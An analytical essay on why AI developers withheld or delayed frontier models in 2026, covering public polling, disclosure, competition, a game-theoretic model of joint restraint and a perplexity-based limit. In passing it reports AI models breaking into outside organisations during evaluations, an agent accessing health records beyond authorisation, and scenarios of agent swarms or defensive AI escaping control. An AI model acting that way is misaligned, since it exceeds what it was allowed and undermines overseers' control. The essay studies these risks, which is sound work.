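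A shortage of computing power does not explain everything Anthropic did. If that had been the only problem, the company could have sold access to the highest bidders. Instead, it gave access and free credits to organisations that maintain important software, and when it did release a model of this class, it blocked requests for help with hacking. Those choices make more sense if Anthropic was worried about misuse. Still, a shortage would make the decision to withhold the model weaker evidence of sincerity, because the company would lose little by turning away customers it couldn't have served.

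### "Trust us"

The security expert Bruce Schneier questioned Anthropic's evidence more than its motives. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that journalists had repeated the company's claims uncritically. He found something "fishy" in its progress report, which listed many vulnerabilities and very few repairs. The big problem, he wrote, was that Anthropic "just says 'trust us'" while refusing to release details.

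Schneier had a point about the partners' findings, but Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, and slow checking and patching explain most of the gap that puzzled him. He also said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. A reader replied that Schneier couldn't know that either without the missing data. The public tests don't rule out his view, since Mythos Preview's clear lead was in writing exploits.

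A company can prove part of such a claim without helping attackers. It writes a full report on an unfixed flaw and runs it through a hash function, a procedure that turns any document into a short string of characters. It then publishes the string, from which nobody can reconstruct the report. After the flaw has been fixed, the company publishes the report, and anyone can run the same function on it to confirm that the strings match. This proves that the company had the report on the earlier date but not how many other flaws it has found, so somebody independent would still have to inspect those.

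### What the public wants

Americans consistently favour slower AI development. The table gives the results of four 2026 polls, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

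| Pollster | Date and sample | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June; 1,007 likely voters online | Should government review of the most capable models be required or voluntary? | Required 65%, voluntary 22% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September; 1,277 adults online | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September; adults nationwide | What should US companies do about the pace of development? | Stop until safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% |
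| AP-NORC | Published 8 October; adults nationwide | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

This preference is older than Mythos Preview. In a 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% of respondents said companies should get AI right even if that slowed progress, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*.

These results suggest that most people would approve of a company that delayed a model it considered dangerous, but the pollsters asked about development or regulation, not about withholding a finished model. Voters also seem reluctant to leave the decision to companies. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 62% preferred government-led safety standards and 24% preferred company-led ones.

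In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, who make these decisions, while 21% had some and 3% had a lot. The poll was published two days after the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so many of the interviews probably took place before that news. But Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview months earlier, and 69% of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. These actions may have affected the companies' reputations, but they did not lead most people to trust the companies' leaders.

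Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, while the government's suspension of Fable 5 was in force. It asked them about a dispute over a model's safety: "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" The US government was chosen by 30% and Anthropic by 14%, while 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion (Verasight, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). Only about a third of those with an opinion chose Anthropic, even though it had built its reputation on caution. But they were comparing it with the government, and may have trusted it more than other AI companies.

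None of these surveys isolates the effect of withholding a model on trust. The closest evidence is an experiment on a different subject in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). Researchers asked people to imagine working at a technology company and believing that its largest AI model had subjective experience. They told some participants that the project had safeguards, told others that it had none, and told a control group nothing about safeguards.

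Among the public, 42% of the control group supported the project. Support rose to 48% among people who learned that it had safeguards and fell to 21% among those who learned that it had none. Learning that safeguards were missing changed support more than three times as much as learning that they existed. If people react to AI companies the same way, a company may gain less from announcing a precaution than it loses when people discover that one was missing. But the scenario was hypothetical, and the researchers measured support for a project, not trust in its owner.

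Researchers could fairly easily test how withholding a model affects trust. They could randomly assign people to read that a company had released a model with filters, withheld it with an explanation, or withheld it and let an independent group confirm the reasons, and then ask each person how much they trusted the company. Detecting a rise from 24% to 30% in the share of people who trust the company would take about 850 people in each group. The experiment would measure only first impressions, and people might react differently after watching the company for a year.

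### Disclosure and silence

Commentators gave companies some credit for restraint. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026) called it encouraging that some of the people building AI had started acting as if it might be dangerous. Scientists also approved when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but the three academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* wanted more than the company's own assurances.

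Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, thought it was "great news" that a company would stop a release when safety tests fell short. But he said OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation, and he wanted independent oversight of such decisions. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed would not necessarily fix the underlying fault.

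Andrea Baronchelli, of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone was debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes failed. He added that the information OpenAI had released didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Denis Newman-Griffis, of the University of Sheffield, said that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see." He welcomed the decision as a small step but wanted governments to lead regulation.

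The three academics show how someone can approve of a decision without trusting the company more, though they are not a representative sample. OpenAI could have answered some of their doubts by publishing the safety criteria, the model's results and the results required for release.

Withholding information about an incident is much harder to defend than withholding information about a test. One incident in 2026 involved access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI knew of it in August, but the Australian government did not hear about it until 10 September, 84 days after the access and at least ten days after OpenAI learned of it. The admission that the response was "not good enough" came only in October.

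A government can't protect people's records or warn them until it knows there is a problem, although a company may need a few days to establish what happened, and an early report can contain mistakes. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra in late September did not make up for OpenAI's delay in reporting. A fair judgment of OpenAI's trustworthiness should cover both what it did with a model that wasn't ready and how quickly it told the people its systems had affected.

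Disclosure can also make a careful company look worse than a careless one. Anthropic found its three break-ins because it reviewed its evaluation runs. A competitor that reviewed none of its runs could truthfully say it knew of no break-ins. If newspapers and customers punish only the company that reports incidents, other companies will learn not to review their runs. A disclosure rule that applied to every developer would reduce this problem, especially if companies also had to report how many runs they had reviewed. In Verasight's survey, 89% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems.

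### Warnings followed by releases

In April 2026 many people understood Anthropic to mean that it would never release Mythos. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ headlined its report *Fail Safe: Why major AI player Anthropic won't release its new model*, and *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, described a model Anthropic "had no intention of releasing to the public". That was not Anthropic's stated plan. Axios pointed out that the company released a public version less than three months after treating existing safeguards as insufficient.

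Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* asked why Anthropic released Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous, and why the company then fought a government that was doing what Anthropic claimed to want. The article found the company's actions understandable but thought its justifications for them encouraged cynicism. Anthropic answered the first question by pointing to Fable 5's filters. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Nolan that the company was releasing the model because it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place".

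That answer is consistent with the original warning, which was about a model without adequate safeguards. But someone who remembers only that a company called a model too dangerous and then sold it may take the next warning less seriously. A good warning can also look like a false alarm to the public if defenders repair their software because of it and the attacks never come.

There is little evidence so far that repeated warnings have lost their effect. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In the Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. A three-point change could easily be chance in samples of that size, but it gives no sign that people had stopped worrying. However, these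 questions don't measure whether people believe a particular company's warnings, and the summer's break-ins may have raised concern while repeated warnings were losing their effect.

Amodei does not think warnings are the main reason people distrust AI. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), he called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that went back decades and extended to governments and companies in general. He thought the industry would win people over by delivering benefits, such as curing cancer, rather than by marketing. This is plausible, but it is also a convenient view for him to hold because he often issues warnings himself.

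Companies could protect their credibility by issuing warnings that people can check later. In June, for example, Anthropic forecast how soon other companies would have Mythos-class models, and anyone can compare that forecast with later test results. Amodei also warned, as 凤凰网 reported in October, that swarms of AI agents might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He gave no probability, so if nothing of the kind happens by the end of 2027, people still won't be able to tell whether he exaggerated the risk.

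## What one company's restraint achieves when rivals continue

A developer that holds back a model has no control over what its competitors do. In February 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Tech Trenches reported. The argument behind his remark has three premises:

1. Rivals will soon offer whatever the restrained company withholds.
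2. Those rivals are less careful.
3. The restrained company loses money, staff and influence that it could have used to make AI safer.

Restraint is futile if only the first premise is true, and harmful if all three are, because customers and influence then move to less careful companies.

### Testing the premises

Rivals catch up quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced the restricted Mythos Preview. But whether a rival's model cancels the benefit of restraint depends on how the harm would happen. An attacker needs only one capable model, so withholding a model prevents little misuse if a competitor sells an equivalent with weak filters.

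One company's restraint can reduce the risk of accidents even when rivals continue, because each model adds its own risk. Suppose two companies each run a model that has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, independent of the other. The chance of at least one accident is 19%. If one company stops using its model, the chance falls to 10%. The reduction would be smaller if the rival took over the first company's customers and ran its own model more.

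The first premise also treats rivals' timetables as fixed, when they partly depend on what other companies release. After Google released Gemini 3, for example, OpenAI paused less important projects and hurried out GPT-5.2 in December 2025, according to insiders cited in Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’*. If releasing a model makes rivals hurry, withholding one may reduce that pressure.

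The second premise is plausible when applied to DeepSeek, which released a strong model without publishing safety tests. It is much weaker when Anthropic and OpenAI apply it to each other, since both have had models break into outside organisations. Each may believe it is more careful than the other, but at most one can be right. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. A company in that position doesn't know whether the second premise is true.

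Anthropic's share prospectus gives the third premise some support. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, the company told investors that new models drive its revenue, that two customers provided nearly a quarter of the previous year's revenue, and that many of its largest customers have no long contracts. A company in that position could lose business quickly if it fell behind.

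A short delay can do a company little harm. In February 2025, shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety staff warned that the model might help people make biological weapons. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, was closing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion, and competitors were preparing their own models. He ordered more tests anyway. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025).

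A company's influence on its rivals is harder to measure. Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about Anthropic, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, includes "you can't do safety from second place". But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads Amodei as admitting in November that a company can improve its rivals' practices from second place. As an example, Amodei said he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits exaggerate how much they care about a practice in order to fit in. If the method works, Anthropic needs to attract good researchers but doesn't need the best model.

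### Releases and training

A company that withholds a finished model can still use it to build the next one, so it can keep its technical lead even while giving up sales. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Customers saw less of that lead, but Anthropic could still use the model internally. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, expected other companies to do the same. He said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

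A company that stops training loses some of its technical lead while its rivals continue. If it is three months ahead and stops for six weeks, it loses almost half its lead. If it is six to twelve months ahead, which is Amodei's estimate for American companies over Chinese ones, it loses between an eighth and a quarter. It may lose less if its staff use the time to find more efficient ways to train. Competition is therefore a stronger argument against one company pausing training than against one company delaying a release, but delaying releases does little to slow the technology.

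It is also harder for outsiders to confirm that a company has stopped training than to see whether a model is on sale. When Anthropic announced its six-week delay in November, Tech Trenches objected that no outsider had seen the original start date or would see the new one. The site still believed that Anthropic had postponed something, because the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus of 26 October, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Anthropic listed such delays there among the risks to investors.

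### A two-company example

Suppose companies A and B each have a model that would be safer after a few more months of work. Each can ship its model now or hold it back. The table shows how much each company gains.

| | B holds back | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A ships** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If company B holds back its model, company A gets a payoff of 4 by shipping and 3 by holding back. If B ships, A gets 2 by shipping and 1 by holding back. Shipping is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both ship and get 2, though each would get 3 if both held back.

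If shipping carries a penalty of 2, each company does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. A company that ships alone gets 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get if it also held back. If both ship, each gets 0, and either could have got 1 by holding back.

Any penalty above 1 would have this effect, because shipping was worth exactly 1 more than withholding in each case. The penalty also has to be likely enough. If the chance of being caught is q, a penalty of 2 has an expected value of 2q, which exceeds 1 only when q is more than one half.

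Several things could supply the penalty:

- **Law.** Amodei has proposed blocking the training or deployment of models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, according to WPXI. An American law could bind every company in the United States but not those in China.
- **Liability.** Courts can make a company pay for harm it causes through carelessness. Amodei wants to keep that liability but doesn't think it is enough by itself. A company pays only after the harm, and a catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth.
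- **Buyers.** Anthropic's prospectus predicts that the market will reward safe systems. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its training delay, but index funds had to buy them that day because MSCI was adding the company to its indexes. Share prices also reflect what investors think, and customers may behave differently.
- **A verified agreement.** Companies could promise each other to hold back and let inspectors check. Inspection raises q, and a company that breaks the agreement can expect the others to stop holding back.

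The last of these can work without fines if the companies expect to face the same choice many times. Suppose each holds back until the other ships, and then ships every time afterwards. A company that breaks the agreement gains 1 immediately, because it gets 4 instead of 3, but loses 1 in every later round, because it gets 2 instead of 3. If it values each round at a fraction d of the one before, its later losses are worth

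d + d² + d³ + … = d / (1 − d).

This is at least 1 when d is one half or more, so a company that cares enough about later rounds will keep the agreement. But a company may not care about later rounds if it expects to win the race for good. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in "closing the loop", meaning using AI to improve AI. A company that thinks the next step could settle the competition has more reason to break an agreement.

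The example leaves out other companies, any of which could release a model while A and B hold back. It also leaves out the option of releasing a model with safeguards, and it counts only the companies' gains, not the effects on the public.

It also predicts that no company will ever hold back alone, yet OpenAI did so with GPT-6.1 Astra, possibly because shipping a defective model can be worth less to its developer than the value given in the table. An assistant that exceeds its authority may damage the systems of customers, who may then leave or sue. A company can therefore have selfish reasons to hold back a model that would harm its own customers, but it has weaker reasons when the harm would fall mainly on strangers, unless the law makes it pay for that harm.

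### Anthropic's first Claude and its pledge to pause

Amodei says Anthropic held back its first Claude in 2022 to avoid starting an arms race, but the race began anyway. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Microsoft's Bing chatbot followed about ten weeks later, and Claude came out in March 2023. Anthropic's restraint may have delayed the race by some months, but nobody can know how rivals would have reacted to an earlier release of Claude.

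This case supports the premise that rivals fill the gap, but it is evidence against the idea that a company that loses first place permanently loses its influence. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion and OpenAI at about $852 billion, according to Tech Trenches. In November Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Few companies recover that well, so Anthropic's success doesn't show that another careful developer would recover too.

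In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it could no longer keep its models safe. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter protections at each higher level, and Anthropic promised to define each level before its models reached the one below.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under Level 3 protections without publishing the detailed warning tests it had promised for Level 4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text containing that promise was outdated and that its current policy defined the abilities that would trigger Level 4.

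Version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, replaced the pledge with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which contain public goals that the company grades itself against. Kaplan argued that the change renewed Anthropic's commitment to safety, because the world is no safer if one company pauses while the rest continue. Tech Trenches found his logic sound and therefore more worrying, since Anthropic had dropped the industry's firmest promise once keeping it became a disadvantage.

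Kaplan's reason has some merit, because a promise that a company won't keep falsely reassures the public. But a pledge to pause only makes a difference when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, usually because of competition. If a company drops the pledge because rivals are ahead, it does so when the pledge would have mattered most.

Anthropic's later conduct doesn't fully match the new policy or its critics' view of it. In June 2026 it offered to slow down only if every rival did the same. Its prospectus said that Amodei's call for a slower industry "does not describe our own model development or release timelines" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Yet in November it delayed training by six weeks without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic could apparently accept a delay of that length on its own, but this is not evidence that it would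 pause for a year.

### What rivals did while OpenAI held back

OpenAI paused various kinds of training between August and October 2026 and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. Its rival Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI halted training of its most capable models and ten days after Amodei publicly called for a slowdown. Anthropic said the call was mostly about future models that could fully automate AI research, according to Dagens PS.

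Anthropic followed with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. By mid-November, Fable 5.2 had beaten GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it on a broad index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) also reported that Gemini 4 Carbon launched at a lower price than GPT-6 Astra.

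OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. It scored 62 on the same index, behind Fable 5.2 at 65 but ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost. That comparison excludes nine tasks on which a substitute model replaced Fable 5.2. OpenAI also charged 20% less for ordinary input and output than for GPT-6 Astra.

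The pauses did not push OpenAI out of the leading group, and they didn't obviously drive its customers to Anthropic. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which included OpenAI's August and September pauses. He considered that disappointing by Anthropic's standards, and thought Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI partly because OpenAI's Astra was impressive. But OpenAI had already trained Astra, so the commercial cost of a training pause may appear only when later models are delayed.

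GPT-6.2 Astra was also at least as dangerous as GPT-6.1 Astra by OpenAI's ratings. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI rated it Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It was also the company's first public model rated High for the ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters in response. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra therefore did not keep such abilities from the public for long. Any lasting benefit came from the improvements OpenAI made to the model's behaviour and safeguards in the meantime.

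### Proposals for joint restraint

If one company's restraint achieves too little, several companies could hold back together. The 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" called on people to prepare for a possible slowdown. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by Mowshowitz, describes the debate that followed about when a slowdown would be prudent and whether preparing for one made sense. The news about OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face made many participants far more alarmed.

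In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

Amodei (2026) made a similar case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He had long hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety, but now thought that AI models had to improve more slowly. His plan had three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian countries.

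Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support. According to Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*, Bloomberg had reported the day before that Altman told his staff OpenAI was open to slowing down but worried that competitors would not cooperate. This is the problem in the two-company example, where each company would accept joint restraint but fears being the only one to hold back.

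Competition law may also hinder coordination, since it generally restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging", and Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reported that he wanted a legal waiver from the US government. Without one, a company might risk prosecution for joining such an agreement, even if it improved safety.

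The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's estimate that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. But a two-year American slowdown would use up the country's lead over China unless China slowed down too. Amodei therefore also wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and better protection against model theft.

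By the end of November, Amodei had proposed enforcing restraint through a law that would let government agencies or licensed testers block a model, while OpenAI had proposed standards agreed between developers. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* noted that OpenAI had not said who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

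### A shared limit based on perplexity

A joint limit on AI development needs something to measure. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki proposed perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen before. If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n,

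and perplexity is e raised to that power. For example, a model that gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 has a log-perplexity of about 1.07 and a perplexity of about 2.9. It is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between three equally likely tokens each time. Lower scores are better.

Pachocki published scores for OpenAI's models on the company's internal code. The perplexity column below assumes that he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

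| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| An unnamed recent model | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | New abilities that he cannot predict |

He fears that AI could produce rapid advances in pretraining as early as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring would not keep up. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor their models better. One suitable milestone would be a successor to today's method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

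Pachocki admits that perplexity has several weaknesses. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. The score doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining, including step-by-step reasoning. And nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable. Near that limit, a small improvement in the score could mean a large jump in ability.

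For a limit on development, the most serious of these weaknesses is probably that perplexity doesn't measure the gains from later training. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made in that time. Perplexity could still be useful alongside tests of what finished models can do, and Pachocki proposed using it with other measurements.

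With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same text and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to the score of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores can be compared directly because both companies split text into tokens in the same way. Other developers may not, which would make comparison harder. Anthropic had not published a score. Mowshowitz thought securities law might make publishing one risky until 14 December, when restrictions on what the company could say after its share sale were due to end.

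The proposal required some sacrifice from OpenAI, which gave competitors useful information by publishing its scores. But Pachocki set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relayed Reuters' point that he had not specified the safety milestone or who would verify it. Until developers settle those details, no company can break the limit or show that it has complied.

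### Opposition to a slowdown

President Donald Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If the first country to build much more powerful AI gains a lasting advantage over the others, even a short delay could be very damaging. But the argument depends on the winner being able to control what it builds, and a country that can't may gain nothing by getting there first.

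The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* opposed the plan, calling it an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. That suspicion is easy to understand, because Amodei's chip restrictions are meant to let the United States slow down without losing its lead. The restrictions also give China less reason to join.

Pachocki wants a slowdown, but in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) he gives what he considers the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, which is that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents. He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. The argument is strongest for models that developers can already control, because a defensive system that escapes their control becomes another attacker.

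Amodei opposes a complete halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models. Mowshowitz agrees that developers' conduct matters but finds no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Rivals would also stop under such a pause, so anyone who still opposed it would have to rely on the benefits of AI or on confidence that developers can control it.
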